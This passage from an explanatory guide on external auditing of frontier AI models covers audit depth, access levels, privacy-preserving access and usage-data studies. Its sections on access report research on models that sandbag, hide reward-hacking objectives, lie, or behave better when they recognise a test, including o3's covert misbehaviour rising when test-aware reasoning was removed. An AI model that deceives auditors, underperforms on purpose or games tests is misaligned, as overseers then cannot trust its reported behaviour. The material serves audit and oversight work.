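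This is a short AAL-1 audit. If the auditor had received only an ordinary customer's account, the audit would not have reached even that level. The auditor can report that these 300 requests produced no working attack from the version of 20 April with its filters on. The nine successes show that the model can produce a working attack and that the hospitals' safety depends on the filters. They also make the company's other systems more important, since staff or partners may be using the model without filters.

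Ten more weeks of the same access would produce a more thorough AAL-1 audit. To reach AAL-2, the auditor would also have to:

- examine other important systems, including any unfiltered version in use inside the company;
- repeat a sample of the developer's own cyberattack tests;
- read the full safety case, past incident reports and the records of the decision to release;
- interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams;
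- confirm that the model on sale in May is the one tested in April.

The developer would need to give the auditor access to its files, and the auditor would need a team with expertise in several fields and perhaps at least twice the budget.

### When a conclusion expires

The hospitals' result could be out of date on the day of release if the developer adjusts a filter that morning. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. If one of these changes materially, the level of assurance should drop automatically until someone has reviewed the change. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that no longer meets the terms of its certificate must apply to amend it. But nobody has agreed how large a change to an AI system must be to count, so the contract should list the changes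 that do.

Like the internal-audit scheme of Gomez and colleagues, the proposal sets the frequency of each check by how quickly its subject changes. Once or twice a year, auditors study slow-moving matters such as the security of the company's buildings and networks, how it handles incidents, and its rules for approving a release. A new training run, a release or a serious incident triggers a separate review. Software monitors anything that can change within hours. For the hospitals, it could send the model a fixed set of requests every day and raise an alarm when the answers change.

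Automated checks are necessary because developers do not always announce changes. Some substitute a weaker or compressed model when their computers are overloaded. One early tool, stampr-AI, checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint", a statistical pattern in its answers. However, researchers have hardly studied whether outsiders can reliably detect a change to filters or hidden instructions.

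The interpretation of a result can also change while the model stays the same. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone who had relied on the first version needed to know about the warning, so auditors should keep a list of the people who receive their reports.

### Six conditions for judging any arrangement

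The level of assurance describes how deep an audit goes, but a deep audit can still be done by the wrong people or in too little time. Anderljung and colleagues set out six conditions for effective scrutiny, abbreviated as ASPIRE, which work well as a checklist for the hospitals' test.

1. Access. Can the scrutineers reach everything the question requires? This may include related models, the separate parts of the product, background information and data on its effects. The hospitals' auditor has enough for the narrow claim but not for a judgement of the company.
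2. Searching attitude. Are they trying to find faults that nobody has listed? Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only during official tests, and a developer could likewise prepare a model for familiar questions. The auditor should keep some days free for attacks outside the 300 requests.
3. Proportionality to risk. Does the effort match the model's abilities, its novelty, its uses and the number of people it could affect? Nobody knows a new model's abilities before testing it, so the first estimate has to come from earlier models. Nine successes with the filters off would justify more scrutiny than the hospitals had planned.
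4. Independence. Has the developer given up some control over who does the work and for what pay, over scope and methods, over access, and over what happens to the results? A developer that can withdraw access at any time can veto the whole exercise.
5. Resources. Do the scrutineers have enough time, money and computing power? In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of scrutiny before release, as GPT-4 had received.
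6. Expertise. Does the team include everyone it needs? The hospitals need people who can attack software and people who know how hospitals use it. For some subjects, such as biological weapons, only a few government bodies may have the knowledge.

Major releases now come less than four months apart, so six months of scrutiny would have to begin while the developer was still training the model. Unless scrutiny starts that early, ten days is too short to meet the resources condition by any published measure.

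### Cost, false comfort and too few auditors

Even AAL-1 is expensive for a small developer. Brundage and colleagues reply that the level of assurance should depend on how much harm a mistaken conclusion could do, and that many customers can share one audit instead of each investigating the same model. They expect automation to reduce some costs, though auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow. They concede that careless developers gain an advantage if only careful ones pay for audits, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to take part.

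A low-level audit may do harm if people take it for a guarantee. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl expects competing auditors to offer the quickest and cheapest checks the rules allow. He compares them to the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency hesitated, the bank went to another. Some buyers of AI may not object to a lax auditor, because other people would bear much of the harm. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve auditing methods.

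Scholl criticizes a different plan, in which government-licensed auditors certify developers, who then receive some protection from lawsuits, but the danger applies here too. Besides public oversight of auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts and reports that state the level, the scope and anything left out. Their labels are useful only if readers see them. A hospital told that a model has been "independently audited" should ask for the level, the version and the expiry date, and disregard the claim if the developer cannot supply them.

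The shortage of auditors is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. They admit that this workforce could not audit every frontier developer at the highest levels, but think it could cover the lower levels with help from university researchers, security testers and large professional firms, working under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. They note that independent laboratories for consumer products multiplied once there was enough demand. But those laboratories had decades to grow, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that he expects the lack of time for testing to get worse. Brundage and colleagues also warn that demanding the impossible encourages auditors to cut corners. If governments or customers insist on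 AAL-2 before enough people can do the work, they are likely to get AAL-1 audits labelled as AAL-2.

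## Deciding how much access the auditor needs

The hospitals' auditor had ten days with the model, could turn its filters on and off, and held two interviews. That was enough to test one claim about one version, but not to find out whether the developer had trained the model on patients' records or whether thieves could make a stolen copy more dangerous. Those questions require deeper access, which developers often refuse because it can expose trade secrets and private data. The auditor should therefore be able to explain why the question requires each item requested.

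### Model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Having plenty of one part seldom makes up for lacking another. An evaluator with four days cannot use a thousand pages of documents. Someone who has every document but can only chat with the model will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour).

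Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into Access Levels, which they match to the wording of the EU's Code of Practice.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs and written reasoning; earlier versions; a version without safety training; filters on or off | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Also all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, and the filters themselves |
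| Information | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the product's hidden instructions; brief statements about the developer's own tests; how the safeguards work and perform | Also tool settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | Also the detailed contents of datasets, full test reports and the rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
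| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with much greater abilities | Models with a step change in abilities, or releases that depend on the result |

These access levels describe what an evaluator receives, while the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how far readers can rely on the evaluator's conclusions. Even with AL3 access, a careless evaluator might produce conclusions that readers shouldn't rely on at all.

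Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published practice, earlier research and conversations with experts. They did not compare what evaluators find at each level, so the table offers sensible options that have not been tested. Even AL1 requires more time than many evaluators get. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 could use versions without filters or safety training, but none had continuous access for more than three weeks, or about 15 business days. In that time evaluators mostly reuse existing tests, because they cannot design new ones or repeat those that fail. If access lasts longer, however, the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that customers receive something different from what was tested.

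Researchers define the grades of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) as grey-box access, while Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count it as white-box. A contract should therefore list the specific kinds of access the auditor will get, because the parties could disagree about what "grey-box access" includes.

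### What each kind of access reveals

If a model produces no attack code, it may be unable to write it, it may have learned to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the request. Switching the filters off rules out a blocked request. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, also rules out a learned refusal. The hospitals' auditor found nine working attacks with the filters off, and might have found more with a helpful-only version.

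Fine-tuning a model lets an auditor see what it could do after someone else modifies it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. Someone who stole a model could do the same, as could a customer if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model does not show in tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made some models sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform in tests. Training these models on a single correct answer restored their full performance. But it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not prove sandbagging.

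Access to word probabilities lets an auditor detect rare answers with fewer requests. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous yes-or-no question once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who sees only the answers and asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing a "yes". An auditor who can read the probabilities sees the 1-in-1,000 probability after a single request.

Activations matter most when a model's outputs may be misleading. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to activations because models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. In its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found signs of this recognition in the written reasoning at a rate of 0.8 per cent, and unwritten signs in the activations at a rate of 6.5 per cent. Apollo tests models for deception and would itself use the access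 it recommends, but its argument also draws on an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. Researchers deleted passages of the model's reasoning that mentioned a possible test, an edit ordinary users cannot make, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent.

Activations are hard to interpret, however. Anthropic obtained its higher figure partly with a tool that turns activations into English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards such a tool when a second program can rebuild the activation from the description, whether or not the description is true. The tool might describe an activation as a belief about being tested when it is only a response to artificial wording in the prompt. Researchers can alter the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but a change would show only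 that the activation affects behaviour, not what it represents.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to everything other than the model itself, such as training data, source code, internal test results and records of decisions. Brundage and colleagues treat it separately from the other levels of access, because an auditor can have a model's weights without having seen records of the decision to release it.

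An auditor with access to the training data can answer questions that can't be settled by chatting with the model. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. The hospitals' auditor could search for patient records, and could check whether the training data had included the test questions, in which case the model's good answers might be memorized.

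Documents mainly help auditors choose their tests. If the developer has already tried 5,000 requests in English, the auditor can concentrate on other languages. The developer's code and settings also save time, since finding the right fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months.

Charnock and colleagues leave interviews out of their lists, perhaps because they had tests of dangerous abilities in mind. An auditor checking the company's conduct needs them. A log may show that a manager approved a release, but only the people involved can explain that the safety team had asked for another week. The auditor also needs to check their accounts against the records, since staff may protect themselves or misremember.

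### The case against black-box audits

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of the leading models had relied on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that month that this was too little for a rigorous audit, though some of their reasons are stronger than others.

The best-supported argument for white-box access is that it helps auditors search for failures. A language model can receive more possible inputs than anyone could try, so black-box auditors look where they expect trouble. White-box auditors can use gradients, which show how a small change in any part of the input would alter the result, and a program can follow these step by step towards a failure. This works best with images. Text is harder because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, so auditors sometimes alter the model's activations instead. Gradient searches can also find strings of apparent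 nonsense that defeat a model's safeguards and that no human tester would think of typing. Researchers developed several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on a model with public weights, then trying the resulting attacks on the closed models.

This last example also weakens the argument a little, because it shows that auditors can get some of the benefits of white-box methods without white-box access to the model they are auditing. However, an attack developed on one model may not work on another, and its failure is weak evidence that the second model is safe.

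Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot flatters its users' political views. Black-box testing can only collect examples in which it did not. The auditor would have better evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, since the model could hardly adapt to information it did not represent. This is right in principle, but the classifier might have been too weak to find the information. If it did find the information, the auditor would still have to test whether the model used it.

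Another argument for deeper access is that black-box results do little to help developers fix a model. A developer who learns only that certain prompts fail can train the model on those prompts without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues conclude that every audit report should state what access the auditors had, and that questions with higher stakes call for deeper access. To address fears about leaks, they suggest that developers can keep the weights on their own machines and let auditors run tests there.

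Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs. They add that it lets the auditor observe what the system actually does, works on any kind of model, makes tests easy to repeat, and gives developers less reason to fear leaks. The two papers disagree less than their arguments suggest, since Cen and Alur leave open when auditors need more than black-box access, and Casper and colleagues accept that hand-written prompts have produced some of the most effective attacks on language models.

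The evidence for the 2024 case is weak. Casper and colleagues reviewed techniques, many of them developed on image classifiers or small models. They did not run an experiment in which auditors with different levels of access looked for the same fault.

### Auditing games

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a contest in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring used in training instead of doing what its designers wanted (reward hacking), and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

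*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed had only API access. A successful team had both the weights and the training data.

The result supports Casper and colleagues, but the experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and teams differ in skill. Because the weights and training data were provided together, the result also does not show which of them the developer should hand over. If reading the data was enough, an auditor might succeed with a tool for searching it and no white-box access to the model.

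White-box methods did less well in later games. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Reading the activations helped an AI auditor guess the secrets, but black-box methods helped more. The best of these was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

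Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses named the behaviour.

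With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent using only inputs and outputs. For this tool, a second model wrote many different openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of in the usual chat format. White-box tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the versions that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on versions with stronger training in secrecy.

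The agent often had good evidence and misread it. When one version cheated on programming tasks, a white-box tool picked out activity related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model or a skilled person might use the same evidence better. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in how much access auditors demand, but they released their models and methods so others can check the result.

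The game run by Taylor and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their auditors had to decide which models were sandbagging. Reading outputs failed because the opposing team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. Detectors that read activations did somewhat better, though harmless quirks triggered false alarms. Fine-tuning worked best, but even with it the auditors misjudged most of the models.

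In all these games, researchers planted the faults, and did so quickly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how the faults are planted, and that tools which uncover planted behaviour may not work on faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make white-box tools look better than they are.

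The games show that the kind of black-box access matters a great deal, but not that deeper access is always better. Many customer accounts do not let an auditor write the start of the model's reply or turn off the chat format, although neither ability reveals weights or activations. An auditor who cannot get white-box access should at least ask for both of these abilities.

### Trading access for data and computing power

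In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) considered whether a developer that will not open its model could offer more queries or computing time instead. Arguments about access tend to leave out this possibility. It matters in practice because the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a site that hosts AI models, could not query the main model involved.

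Goyal and colleagues used a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers, as the auditor. They varied its access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), one at a time from the output inwards. Data was the number of queries or recorded conversations, and compute was the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times on three audit tasks.

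To measure fairness, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and let the probe see between 4 and 100 queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 could make a gap of 0.15 look like 0.05. This pattern makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, and the sampling error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so 100 queries give about a fifth of the error of 4.

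A dishonest developer might manipulate an audit by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each false answer, they chose a similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence, so that the answer wouldn't look odd.

They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC differs from accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, which also depends on how common manipulation is and how high a suspicion score must be before the auditor flags a response.

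Probes given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, for a total of only about 0.69. When probes were given more than predictions, more queries helped, up to about 100 for each model. A developer willing to fake an answer might try to fake the hidden layers too, though it is harder to make several layers agree with each other and with the query.

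For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B) and conversations from the Liars' Bench benchmark. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. They gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instruction to deceive.

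Access to one hidden layer greatly reduced the amount of data the probes needed. With 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90. With 100 conversations and the hidden layer nearest the output, they averaged 0.92. With that layer and all 3,000 conversations, they reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Scores varied widely between models, and probes given only the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, unlike the other models, more data could make up for the missing layers.

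The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When Llama and Mistral lied by choosing an answer they would not normally give, the probes were no better than chance. Extra data often made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had overfit to one kind of lie. An auditor who reports a detector's score should therefore say which kinds of lie it was trained on and also test it on others.

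Charnock and colleagues say that different aspects of access do not seem to replace one another, while Goyal and colleagues describe access, data and compute as partly exchangeable. Both can be right, because whether one can substitute for another depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. An auditor measuring a fairness gap could reasonably accept more queries instead of access to hidden layers, but one looking for faked answers should not, because even a million more predictions would not reveal the fraud.

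The numbers will not transfer directly to a commercial audit. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks had only five input features. The lie-detection task used one benchmark and models of up to 72 billion parameters, none of them a closed commercial model. Other methods might achieve more with the same resources. Some of the published charts show the best of the 64 runs, a better result than an auditor with one attempt can expect. Goyal and colleagues did not test the value of weights, training data or documents, so their results don't show which of these the hospitals should ask for.

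### Matching access to the question

The table below lists the least access that could answer each audit question. Minimal access can be enough to show that a fault exists, but an auditor who finds none may need deeper access. Every row assumes the auditor has enough time to do the work.

| Audit question | Least access that could answer it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product give customers dangerous answers? | An ordinary account and many queries | Rare failures |
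| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Outputs, with enough queries for each group | A small sample |
| Is the model unable to do harm, or merely refusing? | A helpful-only version with the filters off | Poor prompting may miss an ability |
| Could a thief or customer undo the safety training? | Fine-tuning | Others may have better data or more time |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Honest models may improve too |
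| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Outputs, with freedom to begin its replies and leave the chat format; then activations and training data | Known methods may miss objectives that nobody planted |
| Does the model behave better because it recognises a test? | Written reasoning that the auditor can edit; activations for unwritten signs | Activations are hard to interpret |
| Are the developer's responses really the model's own? | Raw scores, and preferably hidden layers | The developer may fake these too |
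| Is the model lying? | Replies and many labelled examples; one hidden layer is much better | New kinds of lie |
| Did the developer train the model on private or illegal material? | A search of the training data | The developer may leave out a dataset |
| Did the company follow its own release procedure? | Internal records and staff interviews | Missing records and guarded answers |

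## Giving access while protecting secrets and user data

A hospital group may want its auditor to search a developer's training data or read what patients type into a chatbot, but this would expose the developer's secrets or the patients' private information. The auditor also has information to protect, such as its test questions. Several methods let both sides learn what they need without revealing everything, though few have been seriously tested on a leading model.

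### What each side could lose

A developer's worst loss is the model's weights, because it cannot recall copies once they are out. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes this case and others. A rival can also imitate a model without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. Developers' methods are also valuable, and US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of the hardware and software in the company's AI training centres.

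Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and ordinary queries and test results as the least risky overall. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts increase the risk at every level. The ratings are based partly on workshops with experts, and few of the incidents behind them began with an outside evaluator. The study, which Google supported, is a useful list of risks to guard against, but it is weak evidence that auditors are a common source of leaks.

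A leak of users' conversations, or of an auditor's notes on how to defeat a filter, would mainly harm the public.

The auditor's main risk is that the developer will find the hospitals' 300 requests in its logs and train the model on them. Security specialists would then have to write a new set. Government testers have a harder problem because their questions about biological weapons may themselves be secret.

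### Structured access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, take the term from Toby Shevlane, who defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. Technical and bureaucratic limits stop the user from doing harm with the system, and from getting round the limits by changing or copying it. A customer's API is already a simple version. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what else they needed, and recommended a separate "research API" with these features:

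- information about which model is answering, its relative size, and how the developer trained it;
- word probabilities, and control over how the model picks words;
- old versions that stay available after a new release, so that others can repeat an experiment;
- fine-tuning, with an account of the procedure used;
- families of models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning.

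Model families are the least familiar item and perhaps the most useful. If a researcher finds a fault in the fine-tuned version of a model but not in the original, fine-tuning probably caused it. A researcher with access to only one version would have to guess at the cause.

The list leaves out inspection of the model's internals, which Bucknall and Trager thought too sensitive to offer while the methods for using it were immature. That omission is harder to justify now that evaluators read activations for signs that a model recognises a test. It is less clear whether an interface could offer this access safely. One interviewee thought researchers could map where a model handles a piece of information without seeing the actual numbers. Another replied that any such map would reveal the model's design. Anyone with extensive access to activations can also approximate the weights, so "read-only"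 access is less safe than it sounds.

Bucknall and Trager suggest tiers, with the most sensitive access reserved for the most trusted researchers, and a board separate from the company's own research to judge each project. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) goes further and recommends a programme with an independent mediator. The mediator seems better, because a company that chooses which researchers get access can pick friendly ones.

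### Four technical means

A research API hides the model's weights from the auditor, but the developer can still see every question the auditor asks. Privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people compute with data they cannot see, can also hide information from the developer, such as the auditor's questions.

| Means | What it hides, and from whom | Main cost | Use with the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
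| Secure enclave | Weights from the auditor; test questions from the developer | Special hardware and much engineering | Plausible, but trials have been small |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each side's data from the other | Very heavy computing and constant messages | Poor for running a model, better for small comparisons |
| Differential privacy | Each person's data from the auditor | Less exact results | Good for usage statistics, where model size is irrelevant |
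| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights from the auditor | Far more computing than the answer itself | Poor for routine use |

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware. It encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and it issues a signed certificate showing which program ran. The developer would load the model, the hospitals' auditor would load the 300 requests, and both would approve the program beforehand. Both must trust the chip's maker and trust that nobody can infer the secrets from side effects such as timing. They must also agree on what the enclave releases. If it releases only a score, the auditor learns that nine attacks worked but cannot read them to see why.

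*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing the enclave's certificates in a public register, so users can check that the model they are talking to passed its audit. Its prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1, a model with public weights.

In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of every secret number, and each share is meaningless on its own. To hide a 7, one computer might hold 12 and another −5. The computers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. A language model typically performs billions of multiplications for each word or part of a word it writes, about one per active parameter. The method therefore makes more sense for a small job, such as checking whether any of a hospital's patients appear in the training data without either side showing the other its list.

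Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to the results, while the developer keeps the original data. A procedure is ε-differentially private if including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If each person contributes one conversation, adding noise with an average size of 1/ε to a count meets this standard. At ε = 0.1 the average error is 10, which hardly matters in a count of 25,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. Each additional query weakens the protection, so ten counts at ε = 0.1 add up to an ε of 1.

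A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The developer first publishes a digital seal of its model's weights, so it cannot change them unnoticed. It then sends each answer with a proof that the sealed model produced it from the auditor's question. This would expose faked answers like those Goyal and colleagues simulated. It would not show that customers get the sealed model unless their answers also came with proofs. An enclave's certificate gives similar assurance with less computation, provided the auditor trusts the hardware.

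### The OpenMined pilots

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The paper names all four methods among the software's building blocks, but neither trial tested multi-party computation or zero-knowledge proofs on a large model.

The first trial, in 2023, examined the recommendation algorithm of the French video site Dailymotion rather than a language model. Dailymotion put data on its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data of the same form, which they used to write their code. The researchers then proposed testing whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion read the proposal and the code, approved them, and ran the code on the real data. The researchers found that highly suggestive videos got no disproportionate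 boost. Because the researchers never saw the data, both sides avoided a long legal review.

In the second trial, the UK AI Safety Institute used biology questions to test a model supplied by Anthropic. An enclave held the model and the questions, and hid each side's material from the other. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model, and each side could veto any computation. Once everything was in place, the test took under two hours. The trial didn't put any secrets at risk, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions were also public.

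Beers and Toner conclude that developers can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. A rehearsal with an obsolete model is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as they say the largest models will need significant further engineering. Their argument that technology alone is not enough is more convincing. In both trials the owner could reject any question, and an owner with something to hide would do so. They therefore want laws that require companies to accept important research, as EU law already does for data from large online platforms.

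### Reading rooms, codenames and redactions

An auditor cannot use an enclave to judge whether a manager ignored a warning. That requires reading internal records, which an auditor who is not embedded in the company usually does in a reading room on the developer's premises. The files are kept on a machine that cannot send anything out, and the developer checks any notes before they leave. This protects documents well and suits the review of a safety case or a release decision. However, it is slow, and Beers and Toner count secure facilities among the reasons that outside research is hard to expand. The contract should let the auditor choose the files and keep private notes, or the developer will learn which problems the auditor has noticed.

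Auditors also need internal rules for protecting confidential information. METR, which published its policy in February 2026, sorts information into six levels, from public to known only within one project, and marks documents and chat channels with their level. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. Only the people testing a model can see its answers. New employees practise answering mock questions from a curious outsider, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting a secret in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, and confirming that METR does not have access to some model, which can help people infer which models it does have access to.

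These rules leave the people who know most about unreleased models among the least free to discuss them. METR, for example, tells its staff not to comment on AI companies from private knowledge, and to avoid sweeping claims, such as that a company has nothing close to a certain capability. An audit contract should specify which findings the auditor may publish, because a general promise of secrecy will also cover findings that embarrass the company.

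A fair redaction rule lists the permitted grounds for removing material and requires the redactor to mark and explain each cut. It also lets someone independent read the full version and decide disputes.

### Outside questions about Claude conversations

Anthropic's usage-data pilot came close to following that rule. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, material that could help people break its usage policies, and accuracy. The teams were free to publish unwelcome results.

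Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers wrote questions such as "what task is the user working on?" and first tried them on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. Claude then answered each question for every conversation in the sample. Software grouped similar answers and dropped groups with too few people or conversations, and Claude described the remaining groups. Anthropic's staff checked the descriptions. The researchers received the descriptions and the tallies, but did not see any of the conversations.

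Anthropic removed or redacted groups that described how users had got round its safeguards, and told the researchers why. The cuts affected less than 5 per cent of conversations in each study, though Anthropic's own team had the final say. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

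*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford results, from 249,834 conversations and 17 questions. People directed the work in 72 per cent of conversations, and about half contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding. Consequential tasks appeared in 56 per cent of the conversations that contained a task. Since 34 per cent of all conversations contained none, the overall share is about 37 per cent, not over half as Anthropic's summary states.

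The other two teams had only early results in August. Oxford found that people were more positive when Claude was warm, but this does not show whether either caused the other. METR found signs that newer models save programmers more time. METR's earlier *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covered 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff, and its estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times faster. For that study, METR could at least open the transcripts when a figure looked odd.

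### What the aggregates cannot show

Researchers who see only tallies cannot easily tell when Claude has mislabelled a conversation. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations and reworded it until Claude's labels matched their own on all ten. This is a weak check, because a labeller that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of labelling ten new examples correctly (0.75¹⁰), and these ten had already been used to reword the question. WildChat also contains more casual and creative chat than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading groups on the real data. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question for this reason.

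Aggregate data can also support opposite interpretations. As stakes rose from "consequential" to "high", the share of users who substantially reworked Claude's output fell from 60 to 52 per cent, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 to 21 per cent. Shao and colleagues first interpret this as a sign that people study the output most closely when it matters most, and later as a possible weakening of human oversight. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out which interpretation is right.

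The method is least reliable for studying harm, which is what auditors most need it for. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to report a problem when asked to look for one, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. Rare failures may not appear at all, because the software drops or merges small groups. The researchers also cannot confirm that Anthropic ran their questions on the sample it described, although an enclave's certificate might one day let them check.

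The hospitals' chatbot and discharge-note tool would not appear in the data, since the samples left out business and API customers. For those products, the hospitals should keep the conversations themselves and let their auditor read a sample, after getting patients' consent and removing their names.

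## Planning and running an external red-teaming exercise

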